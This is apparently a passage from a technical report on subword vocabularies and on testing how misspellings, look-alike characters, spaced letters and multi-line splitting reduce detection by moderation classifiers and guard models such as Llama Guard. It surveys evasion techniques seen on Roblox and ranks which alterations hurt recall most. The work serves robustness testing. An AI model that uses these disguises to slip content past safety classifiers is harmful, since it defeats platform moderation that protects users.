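A specialised vocabulary splits whole documents, as well as single terms, into fewer tokens. Gu and colleagues measured the average input length in thirteen biomedical datasets with the general and the PubMed vocabulary. The PubMed vocabulary produced 15% to 28% fewer tokens, and since the words were the same, fertility fell by the same percentages. In a dataset about drug interactions, the average input fell from 106 tokens to 76.

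Text split into fewer tokens takes less computation to process, and more of it fits within a model's limit. For their question-answering tasks, Gu and colleagues cut off anything beyond 512 tokens. Inputs in BioASQ, one of the datasets, averaged 702 tokens with the general vocabulary and 541 with the specialised one, so more text was cut off with the general vocabulary. A classifier that cuts off long documents in the same way can miss a prohibited passage near the end.

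### Accuracy on correctly spelled text

Early biomedical models used different vocabularies. *BioBERT* (2019) continued BERT's training on biomedical papers but kept its general vocabulary, partly to keep the two models interchangeable and partly because WordPiece can represent any new word in pieces. *SciBERT* (2019) used a new 30,000-entry vocabulary built from its training papers, and only 42% of the entries overlapped with BERT's. Specialised vocabularies also differ from one another. *A Survey of Pre-trained Language Models for Processing Scientific Text* (2024) gives an overlap score of 0.49 between SciBERT's vocabulary and PubMedBERT's, where 1 means identical.

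Most of the improvement over BERT came from the training text. Gu and colleagues included a task that involved finding the names of drugs and other chemicals in abstracts. The version of BERT that preserves capital letters had an F1 score of 89.99. BioBERT, which has the same vocabulary but far more biomedical training, reached 92.85. PubMedBERT, with a biomedical vocabulary and no general training, reached 93.33. Across all thirteen datasets, BioBERT also beat SciBERT (80.34 against 78.86 for SciBERT's lowercase version), despite its general vocabulary.

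Gu and colleagues also varied PubMedBERT's vocabulary in two experiments. In one, they trained the general-vocabulary model starting from BERT's weights and the PubMed-vocabulary model from scratch. In the other, they trained both models on general text and then on PubMed. The overall score averages six types of task.

| Task | Continued from BERT, general vocabulary | From scratch, PubMed vocabulary | General text then PubMed, general vocabulary | General text then PubMed, PubMed vocabulary |
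|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding chemical names | 93.31 | 93.33 | 92.85 | 93.41 |
| Classifying abstracts by topic | 81.74 | 82.32 | 81.54 | 83.14 |
| Yes/no questions (BioASQ) | 76.41 | 87.56 | 84.14 | 79.00 |
| Overall | 79.96 | 81.16 | 80.34 | 80.03 |

BioASQ, which has only 140 test questions, accounts for about 0.93 points of the from-scratch model's 1.20-point overall advantage, which Gu and colleagues present as a clear gain for the specialised vocabulary. In the other experiment, BioASQ moved in the opposite direction and the overall gain disappeared. Chance probably explains part of these swings, even though Gu and colleagues averaged ten runs, and truncated inputs may explain another part.

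The results are steadier for the two tasks most like content classification. The PubMed vocabulary improved the classification of abstracts by 0.6 points in one experiment and 1.6 in the other, and the detection of chemical names by 0.02 and 0.56. Neither experiment changes only the vocabulary. The starting weights also differ in the first, and in the second the general-vocabulary model is the released BioBERT, which preserves capital letters, while PubMedBERT lowercases everything. On correctly spelled text, the PubMed vocabulary most likely improves classification slightly and the detection of chemical names hardly at all.

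Fertility was a poor predictor of these gains. The drug-interaction dataset had the largest reduction in length, 28%, but its score fell slightly in the from-scratch comparison, from 82.60 to 82.36.

A later scientific model provides similar evidence. *S2ORC* (2019), a large collection of research papers, came with a model that followed SciBERT's design but had its own vocabulary. The two vocabularies had a Jaccard index (shared entries divided by all distinct entries) of 0.536, and the models performed similarly on a range of scientific tasks. The models were also trained on different papers, so the effects of vocabulary and training text could have cancelled out.

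### Splits that follow the meaning

Biomedical words often consist of Greek and Latin parts with fixed meanings. "Nephropathy", for instance, joins *nephr* (kidney) to *pathy* (disease) with a linking *o*. BERT splits it into *ne* + *ph* + *rop* + *athy*, which breaks up both parts. A vocabulary that kept these parts whole might help a model understand a rare term from its components, and Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues built one to test this.

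The researchers began with a dataset of words that people had divided into meaningful parts. On its biomedical words, BERT's tokeniser had an F1 score of only 16.2 against the human divisions, and PubMedBERT's scored 19.2. The researchers then trained a character-level model to divide the words, and it scored 74.1. It could not serve as a tokeniser directly, because it might produce pieces that were absent from a language model's training. They used it to divide the words in a large medical thesaurus, kept the 55,580 pieces that occurred more than once, and added BERT's own vocabulary. The resulting tokeniser, BioVocabBERT, has 80,181 entries and scored 48.5 on the same test.

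Next they pre-trained two models on the same four billion words with the same procedure, one with PubMedBERT's vocabulary and one with the new vocabulary. Splitting terms better made almost no difference to the results. The table shows F1 scores for finding names in text, averaged over three runs.

| Names to find | PubMedBERT's vocabulary | BioVocabBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases (NCBI-Disease) | 87.1 | 86.7 |
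| Diseases (BC5CDR) | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| Chemicals (BC5CDR) | 93.0 | 93.4 |
| Genes and related entities (JNLPBA) | 78.2 | 78.9 |
| Genes (BC2GM) | 83.4 | 83.5 |

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues repeated the test with only 500 training examples, because plenty of labelled data might have hidden a difference. BioVocabBERT then led by 2.0 points on one of the gene datasets and by 0.3 to 0.7 on the other four. They also had the models match each name to the right entry in a medical database without any task-specific training. BioVocabBERT was slightly worse on two of the four datasets and slightly better on the other two.

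A case study suggests why poor splits do so little damage. Averaging the embedding-table rows for *neuromod* and *ulation*, the two pieces of "neuromodulation", gives a vector whose nearest neighbours include "immunomodulation", which shares the piece *ulation* but concerns the immune system. After the model's layers have processed the word, its nearest neighbours are terms such as "neuroexcitation" and "neuroregulation", which the tokeniser splits quite differently. The layers had recovered "neuro" from inside the meaningless piece *neuromod*. This fits the evidence from text-generating models that early layers rebuild words from fragments, although the close analysis covered only a few words.

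Both vocabularies in this comparison are biomedical, so the result doesn't contradict Gu and colleagues. It concerns how a specialised vocabulary splits terms, and it suggests that an auditor shouldn't reject a tokeniser just because its pieces look senseless. However, BioVocabBERT's vocabulary is almost three times as large as PubMedBERT's, which may have affected the results, and it still missed many of the divisions people made. When the researchers had both models guess hidden words, BioVocabBERT did better on fairly common words but worse on the most common ones, many of which have their own token in PubMedBERT. Average scores can therefore hide differences between groups of terms, so a developer should report results for rare terms separately.

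### Adding terms to an existing vocabulary

Few developers can pre-train a model from scratch, but they can add tokens to an existing one. Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues did this for ChEmbed, a model that turns texts into vectors for searching the chemical literature. BERT's lowercase vocabulary contains 994 reserved entries that stand for no word. The researchers trained a WordPiece tokeniser on more than two million systematic chemical names and placed 900 chemistry tokens in the reserved entries, so the model did not grow. "Acetaminophen" became *acet* + *amino* + *phen*, and "chlorofluorocarbon" became *chloro* + *fluoro* + *carbon*. Across their four example names, the average number of tokens per name fell from 6 to 2.75.

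The new entries start with random vectors, so how they are trained matters. Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues compared three training methods against the same fine-tuning on the original vocabulary. They scored the results by mean reciprocal rank, in which a query earns 1 if the right passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on down to tenth place.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Base model, no chemistry fine-tuning | 0.781 |
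| Fine-tuned, original vocabulary | 0.879 |
| Fine-tuned, new tokens, all embedding vectors trained together | 0.869 |
| Fine-tuned, new tokens, old embedding vectors frozen | 0.878 |
| Fine-tuned, new tokens trained first, then everything | 0.882 |

Fine-tuning on 1.7 million chemistry examples produced nearly all of the improvement. The best version with new tokens gained another 0.003, and the other two did worse than the version with the original vocabulary.

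The difference was larger in another search task, where the query asked for compounds with a certain role, such as inhibitors of a blood-clotting factor. Average precision (a score for how near the top the right answers come) was 0.203 with the original vocabulary and 0.315 with the best version of the new one. But most of the descriptions explicitly named the role, and the best version's score fell to 0.091 once the researchers removed that wording. The descriptions also came from a source used in training. The new tokens and the staged training schedule were introduced together here, so either could have caused the gain.

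Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues report, as a side result, that fine-tuning a model for search made it less accurate at classification. This may be their most useful result for someone building a classifier. On chemistry classification tasks, the general-purpose base model had an accuracy of 0.838, which fell to 0.807 after fine-tuning with the original vocabulary and 0.817 with the best version of the new one. The new tokens recovered about a third of the loss, but the base model was still the most accurate.

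Kalamkar, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Tokenization Bottleneck*, made a much larger change and found much larger effects. They added 17,795 tokens to the roughly 128,000 in the vocabulary of Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model, then continued its pre-training on 16 billion tokens of chemical and general text. They gave a second copy the same further training without the new tokens. Of the added tokens, 16,795 were fragments of SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a string of letters, digits and brackets. Toluene is written Cc1ccccc1. The median length of a SMILES string fell from 41 tokens to 10.

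The extended model correctly converted 1,695 of 2,993 systematic names to SMILES, compared with 139 for the copy without new tokens. Its F1 score for predicting drug side effects rose from 0.31 to 0.66. But correct conversions from SMILES to a molecular formula fell from 357 to 77, and the error in solubility predictions rose slightly, with both trained copies far behind the original Llama 3. The new tokens may have hurt formula conversion because it requires counting atoms, and a token that stands for a group of atoms hides how many there are.

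These gains are for formal notation, on which the *TokSuite* models also lost accuracy. A general tokeniser splits SMILES strings without regard to their grammar, and general text contains few examples from which a model could learn to compensate. Drug names are closer to ordinary words. Only 1,000 of the new tokens came from prose, and the most frequent of those were words such as "invention", "mixture" and "preferably". The experiment is therefore a good reason to audit notation separately from names, but it doesn't show that adding a token for every drug name would help.

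### A comparison of medical-text classifiers

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, provide the most direct results on classification. They wanted to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from a language model's training data, so they needed a classifier that marks each token as medical or not. For each of many base models, they trained a linear probe on 8.2 million labelled tokens and kept the base model's weights frozen.

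| Base model | F1, validation set | F1, test set |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, 395 million parameters | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| New masked encoder, 65 million | 0.808 | 0.834 |
| New bidirectional model, two halves of 61 million | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| The same, with half its training text from PubMed | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Bidirectional design at 113 million | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| Bidirectional design at 224 million | 0.856 | 0.894 |

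The bidirectional design uses two models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, and the probe receives the vectors of both. Rathi and Radford also tried SciBERT and BioLinkBERT, another biomedical encoder, but both did worse than ModernBERT-large.

SciBERT did worse than ModernBERT, but the two models differ in training data, size and architecture as well as vocabulary, so the comparison can't show that specialised vocabularies don't help classifiers. BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, all general models, also did worse than ModernBERT, so something other than its biomedical vocabulary could explain SciBERT's result. The new models differ from ModernBERT in training text, architecture and, for the bidirectional ones, training objective.

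The extra PubMed text tests the effect of data rather than vocabulary. It raised the validation score by 0.004 and lowered the test score by 0.003. This may be because about three quarters of the validation documents are academic papers, while the test documents are all educational web pages. Scores on journal abstracts may therefore be a poor basis for choosing a model to classify forum posts.

A token-level F1 score counts a word split into seven pieces seven times and a whole word once, so two tokenisers can give different scores for the same decisions about the same text. The vocabulary can also change the labels. Rathi and Radford labelled tokens from another model's tokeniser, then transferred the labels to their own. They labelled a whole new token medical even if a medical token covered only part of it. To compare vocabularies fairly, a developer should score whole words or whole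 posts, and pre-train the models on the same text with the same objective and architecture, as Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues did.

### Misspelt technical terms

The gains from specialised vocabularies described so far come from text that the researchers had not deliberately misspelt. Such a vocabulary might help or hurt with misspelt terms, and the segmentations suggest reasons for both.

The evidence against giving technical terms their own tokens comes from Wegmann and colleagues, who found that typos in ordinary English reduced performance most in models with large vocabularies. PubMedBERT represents naloxone as a single token, which is lost if the last letter is missing, whereas BERT splits the word into four pieces and keeps three of them. PubMedBERT also had few misspellings to learn from, because it was trained on published abstracts.

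The argument for a specialised vocabulary is that it also has more informative fragments to use when a term is misspelled. PubMedBERT's vocabulary includes *nephr*, so any misspelling of "nephropathy" that keeps the first five letters still begins with a piece at least that long, and few words outside kidney medicine start that way. BERT's tokeniser would begin the misspelling "nephropahty" with *ne* + *ph* + *rop*, as it does the correct word. Those pieces survive the typo but carry little information about kidneys. The surviving share in the audit counts every piece equally and so doesn't capture this difference, which is why an auditor should also look at which pieces remain.

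A direct test would compare two classifiers that differ only in vocabulary, measuring the recall of each on clean and misspelt mentions of the same terms at the same false-positive rate. Suppose the classifier with the general vocabulary catches 92% of clean mentions and 75% of misspelt ones, and the one with the specialised vocabulary catches 94% and 70%. The specialised one gains 2 points on clean mentions and loses 5 on misspelt ones, so it catches more overall only if fewer than 2 in 7 mentions, about 29%, are misspelt. The share of misspelt mentions would be far below that level in a search tool for journal articles, but might not be in a filter for posts whose writers are trying to avoid detection.

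## Measuring how much detection is lost

The recall figures in that example are invented. A developer can measure real ones by running the classifier on the same messages before and after altering them. The measured loss in recall can vary by a factor of four depending on which word the developer alters. A careless test can also make a classifier look robust when it is only flagging everything with odd spelling.

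### The test procedure

The developer needs two sets of labelled messages that the classifier did not see in training, one prohibited and one permitted. The test then has six steps.

1. Make an altered copy of every message and record the kind of alteration.
2. Show the altered copies to people, and drop any that they can't understand.
3. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate, such as 1%, and find the threshold that gives this rate on the clean permitted messages. Keep the same threshold for the rest of the test.
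4. Measure recall on the clean and the altered prohibited messages, separately for each kind of alteration.
5. Measure the false-positive rate on the altered permitted messages.
6. Run the tokeniser on both copies of each message, and report separate results for messages whose segmentation changed and messages whose segmentation did not. Published tests usually leave this step out.

Checking that people can still understand the altered words can remove a large share of the test items. Ye, Le and Lee (2023), in *NoisyHate*, put altered spellings that people had used on social media into 2,120 toxic comments. Five crowd workers compared each comment with its original, clicked on the altered word and rated how well it could replace the normal spelling. Only 1,339 comments passed. Workers rejected more than 30% of the spellings that dropped letters or used special characters. Because the workers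 could see the original, the altered words were easier to read than they would be in a chat.

A stricter check is to hide the original and ask people to identify it. In *SinoGlyphBench*, a benchmark of disguised Chinese text, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed two annotators 572 altered characters without context and asked for the original of each one. The annotators were right 99% of the time. Asking people whether they notice a typo can't replace either check, because a typo that nobody spots may still be easy to understand. Sun and colleagues used this kind of test, giving ten people three seconds per sentence and counting how often they spotted a typo.

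Setting the threshold requires many permitted messages. With 500 messages, a false-positive rate of 1% means five were wrongly flagged, and the standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 500), or 0.44 percentage points. With 10,000 messages, the standard error is 0.1 percentage points.

The altered permitted messages help identify a classifier that treats unusual spelling as a sign of prohibited content. Such a classifier could have excellent recall on altered prohibited text and would rank first in a test with only prohibited items. On a real platform, it would also flag permitted messages that contain typing errors.

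### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 1,000 prohibited messages, 10,000 permitted messages, and a classifier whose tokeniser lowercases all text. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of the unaltered permitted messages, the classifier catches 950 of the prohibited ones. The developer then alters one word in each message, using each of five kinds of alteration on 200 prohibited messages.

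| Alteration | Segmentation changed? | Caught clean | Caught altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed capitals | No | 186 of 200 | 186 of 200 |
| Added letter | Yes | 190 of 200 | 170 of 200 |
| Missing letter | Yes | 192 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| Look-alike character | Yes | 189 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Spaces between letters | Yes | 193 of 200 | 110 of 200 |
| All | | 950 of 1,000 | 726 of 1,000 |

Recall falls from 95% to 72.6%. If the classifier also wrongly flags 350 of the altered permitted messages, compared with 100 of the clean ones, its false-positive rate rises from 1% to 3.5%, so it performs worse on both measures. A classifier that tends to flag odd spelling might instead catch 980 of the altered prohibited messages but wrongly flag 6,000 of the altered permitted ones.

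The fall of 224 caught messages is a net figure. It could consist of 240 messages that the classifier caught clean and missed altered, and 16 that it missed clean and caught altered. McNemar's test uses these two counts to check whether chance could explain the difference:

(240 − 16)² ÷ (240 + 16) = 196

If the alterations had no effect, this value would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation here. The test suits this design because it compares each message with its own altered copy. Aggarwal and Zesch (2022) used the same test on disguised hate speech in *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*.

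### Changed and unchanged segmentation

The classifier catches 67.5% of the altered messages whose segmentation changed (540 of 800) and 93% of those whose segmentation did not change (186 of 200). These counts don't prove that the tokeniser caused the 25.5-point gap.

One problem is that the 200 unchanged messages were all altered in the same way, with mixed capitals. The tokeniser lowercased these, so the classifier received the same tokens as before and had to return the same scores. These messages are useful for checking that the test is running correctly, since any difference between their clean and altered results would point to a bug, but they don't show how the classifier handles a real misspelling. A misspelling changes the letters as well as the tokens, so a classifier that reads single characters might also have missed many of the 260 messages.

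The two groups may also differ in other ways. Terms that break up easily tend to be rare, so the classifier may have seen few examples of them. The developer should therefore compare each group with its own clean result. In this example, recall on the 800 messages fell from 95.5% (764 messages) to 67.5%, a loss of 28 points, while recall on the other 200 stayed at 93%.

A more informative comparison takes messages with the same kind of alteration and groups them by the surviving share from the vocabulary audit. Suppose 90 of the 200 messages with a missing letter keep at least half of the term's original pieces. The classifier catches 75 of those 90, or 83%, and 65 of the other 110, or 59%. Every message has lost one letter, so the kind of alteration can't explain the gap. The missing letter may still have mattered more in some words than in others, and the terms that kept less than half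 of their pieces may be the rarer ones. To prove that segmentation is the cause, the developer would have to change the tokens without changing the letters.

### The choice of word

Sun and colleagues showed in 2020 how much depends on which word contains the typo. The model was their BERT sentiment classifier, not a moderation system. For each sentence, they used the model's gradients (which indicate how strongly each token affects the model's error) to find the most and the least influential word. They then tried several typos on that word. The model's accuracy on clean text was 92.9%. With one typo in the least influential word it was 91.7%, with one in a random word 86.1%, and with one in the most influential word 69.0%. (Another table in the paper gives 70.3% for the last of these.)

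These are worst-case figures, because a sentence counted as wrong if any of the typos tried on it changed the model's answer. A single random typo would do less damage. Sun and colleagues also chose the typos to mislead BERT. On the same misspelt sentences, the accuracy of two older classifiers based on word vectors fell by only about 6 points, from 85.4% to 79.0% and from 85.7% to 79.8%. Those classifiers may be more robust, or their accuracy may have fallen less because the typos were chosen to mislead a different model. A developer who compares two classifiers should therefore choose the alterations without using either of them.

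Aggarwal and Zesch wanted a more realistic way to choose the word, so they asked three people to mark the words in 100 hateful posts that someone trying to avoid a filter would be most likely to disguise. They used the answers to rank the words, then altered the highest-ranked word in each test post. They compared this method with other ways of choosing the word, using 12 kinds of alteration and a range of classifiers. The table shows the average relative fall in the F1 score for hateful posts on a Twitter dataset.

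| Word altered | Fall in F1 |
|---|---|
| Any random word | 3% |
| A random noun, verb, adjective or adverb | 5% |
| A word from existing lists of hateful terms | 11% |
| The word people would disguise | 13% |
| The word with the most influence on a trained classifier | 13% |
| Every word of more than three letters | 16% |

Altering random words would have understated the loss in detection by a factor of four. Three people with no access to any classifier chose which words to alter, and their choices reduced detection as much as choices based on a classifier's internal workings. Altering every word reduced detection only slightly further on this dataset, and it makes a post hard for people to read.

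The loss also depended on the kind of alteration. On the same dataset, putting hyphens between all the letters of a word lowered F1 by 17%, and dropping a letter lowered it by 12%. Mixed capitals lowered it by only 1%, because nearly all the classifiers lowercased their input. These averages are weak evidence about subword tokenisers, because Aggarwal and Zesch included only one classifier that uses one, a compact version of BERT called DistilBERT. The others represented words with vectors built from short sequences of characters.

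HateCheck, a test suite that Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues published in 2021, consists of many small tests, each for one type of hateful or harmless expression. Its spelling tests cover swapped or missing letters, missing or added spaces, and digits in place of letters. Because each test is scored separately, a developer can see, for example, that a classifier handles typos well but fails on every word with spaces between its letters, which an overall average would hide.

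### Guard models and current language models

The results so far are for classifiers from 2022 or earlier. In *PL-Guard*, Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) tested more recent guard models on 900 Polish texts, 200 of them safe. They made a second version of each text with 1 to 20 random changes, such as typos, missing accents and scanning errors. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe texts.

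| Classifier | Clean | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.766 | 0.675 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.840 | 0.753 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 |
| Llama Guard 3, fine-tuned on three datasets | 0.938 | 0.814 |
| HerBERT, fine-tuned on the same three datasets | 0.935 | 0.879 |
| HerBERT, fine-tuned on the PL-Guard data alone | 0.927 | 0.913 |

The fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 had the highest score on clean text but lost 12 points on altered text. HerBERT, a much smaller Polish version of BERT, lost 1.4 points when fine-tuned on the PL-Guard data alone. Adding other datasets, mostly machine translations, made HerBERT slightly better on clean text and clearly worse on altered text. Losses varied even more among general chat models. With one example per category in the prompt, GPT-4.1 fell from 0.841 to 0.542, while GPT-4o-mini fell only from 0.847 to 0.805.

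HerBERT's advantage can't be attributed to its tokeniser, because the model also differs from Llama Guard 3 in size, design and pre-training text. The number of changes is also a problem, because a short text with 20 random changes may be unreadable even to people, and missing it would then be weak evidence of a flaw in the classifier.

*LionGuard 2* (2025) reports a similar test on Singlish, the English-based everyday language of Singapore. The developers made five copies of each text and added random capitals, punctuation and misspellings. The F1 score fell from 87.1 to 85.6 for LionGuard 2, their own classifier, and from 64.0 to 52.2 for OpenAI's moderation model. It rose from 58.4 to 64.2 for the first version of LionGuard.

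It would be surprising if misspellings made a classifier better at its job, and the F1 score alone can't show what happened. Suppose a classifier sees 100 prohibited and 100 permitted texts, catches 45 of the prohibited ones and wrongly flags 10 of the others. Its F1 score is

2 × 45 ÷ (2 × 45 + 10 + 55) = 0.58

where 55 is the number of prohibited texts it missed. If it becomes suspicious of altered text, it might catch 60 and wrongly flag 30, which gives

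2 × 60 ÷ (2 × 60 + 30 + 40) = 0.63

F1 has risen even though the false-positive rate has tripled. The same may be true of the results for the first LionGuard and the figures in *PL-Guard*. This is the reason to report recall and the false-positive rate separately.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *SelfGrader* that Llama Guard let most harmful prompts through in a test where inserted symbols split up words. Measuring how much the splitting contributed would require a result for the same prompts without the symbols.

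Wang and colleagues provide the most detailed results for current models. They instructed 12 general language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to moderate Chinese text. Their 980 texts come from existing collections of toxic and harmless posts. One kind of alteration splits a character into its visible parts, and another replaces some of those parts with similar-looking symbols from other scripts. Each text has one version with only the key phrases altered, one with only the rest altered, and one with both altered.

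Across about 177,000 comparisons, the share of harmful texts that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the false-positive rate rose by 4.7 points. Both error rates rose, so the models had become worse at telling harmful from harmless text, and were not just flagging more or less text overall.

| Part altered | Fall in accuracy (points) | Correct decisions kept | Rise in false positives (points) |
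|---|---|---|---|
| Key phrases | 4.4 | 77.3% | 5.1 |
| Everything else | 2.1 | 81.6% | 4.8 |

As in the English studies, altering the key phrases did more harm than altering the rest of the text. But the false-positive rate rose almost as much when only the rest was altered, which suggests that the models partly treated strange writing as a sign of bad intent. When both were altered, accuracy fell by 8.5 points and the models kept only 68.3% of their correct decisions.

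Overall, the models kept 75.7% of their correct decisions, but accuracy fell by only 5 points because some wrong decisions became right. If accuracy on the original texts was about 65%, as it was in a smaller subset of the benchmark, the models lost about 16 points and regained about 11. Some decisions may have changed for reasons unrelated to the alteration, since language models don't always give the same answer twice. Running the clean texts a second time would show how many. Borderline cases probably contributed too. Before the annotators settled their differences, their agreement on the labels was only 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

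A comparison in *SinoGlyphBench* suggests that the way software encodes text affects detection. Wang and colleagues gave models the same disguised texts both as text and as pictures. In text form, models kept 76.2% of their correct decisions when the disguise used symbols from other scripts, and 83.6% when characters were written as separate parts. In pictures the order was reversed, at 80.7% and 78.1%. The symbols look the same to a reader in both forms, so their extra difficulty in text probably comes from their unusual character codes and the tokens these produce. The evidence is indirect, because only 10 of the 12 models could read pictures and reading a picture introduces errors of its own. Warning the models about disguised characters raised the figure for text with foreign symbols by only 1.4 points, to 77.6%.

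### Synthetic and real alterations

In most of these tests, a program alters the messages. This takes little effort, and it gives the developer the original of every altered message and equal numbers of each kind of alteration. But a program may alter the wrong words, or alter them in ways that people never would.

Ye and colleagues combined the two approaches in NoisyHate. People supplied the spellings, and a program chose each comment and the word to alter in it, picking the word that most affected a BERT classifier. A random generator would hardly ever produce some of these spellings, such as those that use capitals to pick out a second word inside the original. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective API, Google's comment-scoring service, caught 81.4% of the unaltered comments and 67.2% of the altered ones. It was the most robust system tested, and the next best, a BERT model, caught 55.7%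 of the altered comments. The results are from 2023 and include no false-positive rates, because every comment in the set is toxic.

The same study suggests that published test items go out of date. Earlier papers had reported altered sentences that sharply lowered Perspective's toxicity scores, in one case from 0.84 to 0.20. When Ye and colleagues retested that sentence in 2022, it scored 0.88. They rechecked only four sentences, but the contrast with the 14-point loss on human-written spellings is a reason not to rely on old examples, which a classifier's developers may have used to train it.

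Few studies show which alterations people actually use. Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, recorded public chat in four games on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, in 2024 and 2025. They collected about two million messages. Roblox replaces text that its filter blocks with hash signs, so the researchers could see who had been moderated before. They read 12,612 messages from 94 such users and found six kinds of evasion:

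- spreading a message over several lines
- rewording it
- changing the spelling
- using code words or abbreviations
- replacing letters with digits or symbols
- trying one variant after another

Spreading a message over several lines was the most frequent technique. The tests described above would miss this because they score one text at a time. No tokeniser can rejoin a word split across two messages unless the classifier receives both at once, so a test for a chat filter should include short runs of consecutive messages. A spelling test does not cover rewording or code words.

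The audit has limits as a guide to test material. Kaushik and colleagues did not count how often each kind occurred, and they selected users with at least seven masked messages, who may not be typical. These users could also see what the filter had blocked and adapt to it, so people on another platform might develop other habits. The researchers extracted the text from video with character-recognition software, and the results were on average 97% similar to manual transcripts. Some of the odd spellings may therefore be recognition errors, and others are probably unintentional mistakes by young players.

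Real messages also rarely come with an undisguised original, so the developer has to ask someone to write one, and that person may misread the disguise. It therefore makes sense to measure recall for each type of alteration on synthetic examples, and to estimate how common each type is from a sample of real messages.

The mix can matter as much as the classifier. In the worked example, recall was 85% for an added letter, 70% for a missing letter, 60% for a look-alike character and 55% for spaces between letters. On a platform where 30% of altered messages have an added letter, 60% a missing letter and 10% a look-alike character, overall recall on altered messages would be

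0.3 × 85% + 0.6 × 70% + 0.1 × 60% = 73.5%

If 40% had look-alike characters and 60% had spaces between letters, the same classifier at the same threshold would catch only 57%.

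## Testing whether segmentation or meaning explains robustness

A developer who measures 57% recall on altered messages knows how often the classifier misses them, but not why. The cause determines what to fix. If the classifier misses messages because the tokeniser splits altered words into unfamiliar pieces, a different vocabulary or more varied training could help. If the classifier can't identify what a message is about, a new tokeniser will change very little. To find the cause, a developer can take the same prohibited messages and change one thing at a time: the segmentation, the spelling, the word itself or the words around it.

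### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a cycling forum prohibits the sale of second-hand helmets because buyers can't see crash damage. A typical prohibited post reads "Selling my helmet, size medium, worn twice". The vocabulary has a token for "helmet", and the classifier was trained on many labelled posts containing it.

For posts like this one, the two explanations of robustness predict different results in four tests.

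| Change to the post | Prediction if familiar pieces explain detection | Prediction if meaning explains detection |
|---|---|---|
| The tokens *hel* + *met* in place of *helmet* | Recall falls sharply | Recall hardly changes |
| Misspellings that keep more or fewer of the original pieces | Recall rises with the number of pieces kept | Recall depends on how readable the misspelling is |
| "Headgear", which never occurred in the labelled posts | Recall falls sharply | Recall stays close to the clean figure |
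| The misspelt word alone, then in the full post | Recall is similar in both | Recall is much higher in the full post |

Real results will be harder to interpret because a model may also rebuild "helmet" from its letters in the early layers, as Kaplan and colleagues observed in Llama2-7B. Such a model could handle the forced split without using either the familiar token or the rest of the post, so the developer needs the results of all four tests.

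In each test, the developer alters permitted and prohibited messages in the same way, then resets the threshold to give the same false-positive rate. This is done to find out how much information the classifier can still extract from the altered text. A test of a deployed system should instead keep one threshold throughout, because nobody resets it for each message.

### The same letters in different tokens

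To change the segmentation alone, the developer bypasses the tokeniser and gives the model the token IDs for *hel* and *met*, keeping the canonical segmentation for the rest of the post. This isn't possible with a hosted service that accepts only text. A word has many possible splits, so the developer should test several and average the results. These splits should have about as many pieces as the tokeniser produces for typical misspellings of the word. Otherwise, the test will compare words that are split more finely with words that are split less finely.

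Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, ran a test of this kind on three instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow instructions). They used 20 benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and reading. For each question, they drew a segmentation at random from all those finer than the canonical one. They also tried splitting the text into single characters. The table shows what share of its original score each model kept on average.

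| Model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

None of the models had seen such segmentations in training, so these results are strong evidence that a model can use a word without its usual token. The models that scored highest on normal text also had the smallest drops in score, and finer segmentations generally caused larger drops.

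A classifier might do worse than these averages suggest, because they give credit for guesses. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 67.0% with random segmentation. It kept 78% of its score, but guessing would already give 50%. Above that level, it kept only

(67.0 − 50) ÷ (86.2 − 50) = 47%

A yes/no question is closer to a guard model's task than most of the other benchmarks are. All three models kept more of their performance when writing a free answer than when picking an option directly. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model writing a longer answer benefits from rereading its own text, which has normal tokens. A guard model that replies with one word doesn't get this benefit.

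The tolerance for odd segmentations appeared during instruction tuning. Base models, which lack this training, replied with garbled words to input split into single characters. Llama's base model still correctly repeated 90.8% of words with odd segmentations, close to the instruction-tuned version's 92.0%, so base models apparently understood the words and then imitated what looked like bad spelling. Garbled replies matter less for a classifier that outputs only a score, although repeating single words is much easier than judging a post.

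Zheng and colleagues also showed the Llama models two versions of a word, one misspelt and one spelt correctly but segmented oddly, and asked which was misspelt. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned one 55.8%, where guessing gives 50%, so the models barely distinguished odd segmentation from misspelling. The test therefore does not fully isolate the effect of segmentation, because changing the tokens also changes the apparent spelling.

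The size of the loss also depends on the task. Steger and colleagues found a larger loss on questions about the letters in words than on questions about meaning. Content classification depends mostly on meaning, so its loss should be smaller.

### Misspellings that keep more or fewer pieces

Comparing two misspellings of the same word is a better test than grouping misspellings by the surviving share from the vocabulary audit, because those groups contain different words, some of which may be rarer than others. Each misspelling has one wrong letter and people can read both equally well, but one keeps most of the word's original pieces and the other keeps none. If recall is the same for both, the classifier does not rely on the surviving pieces.

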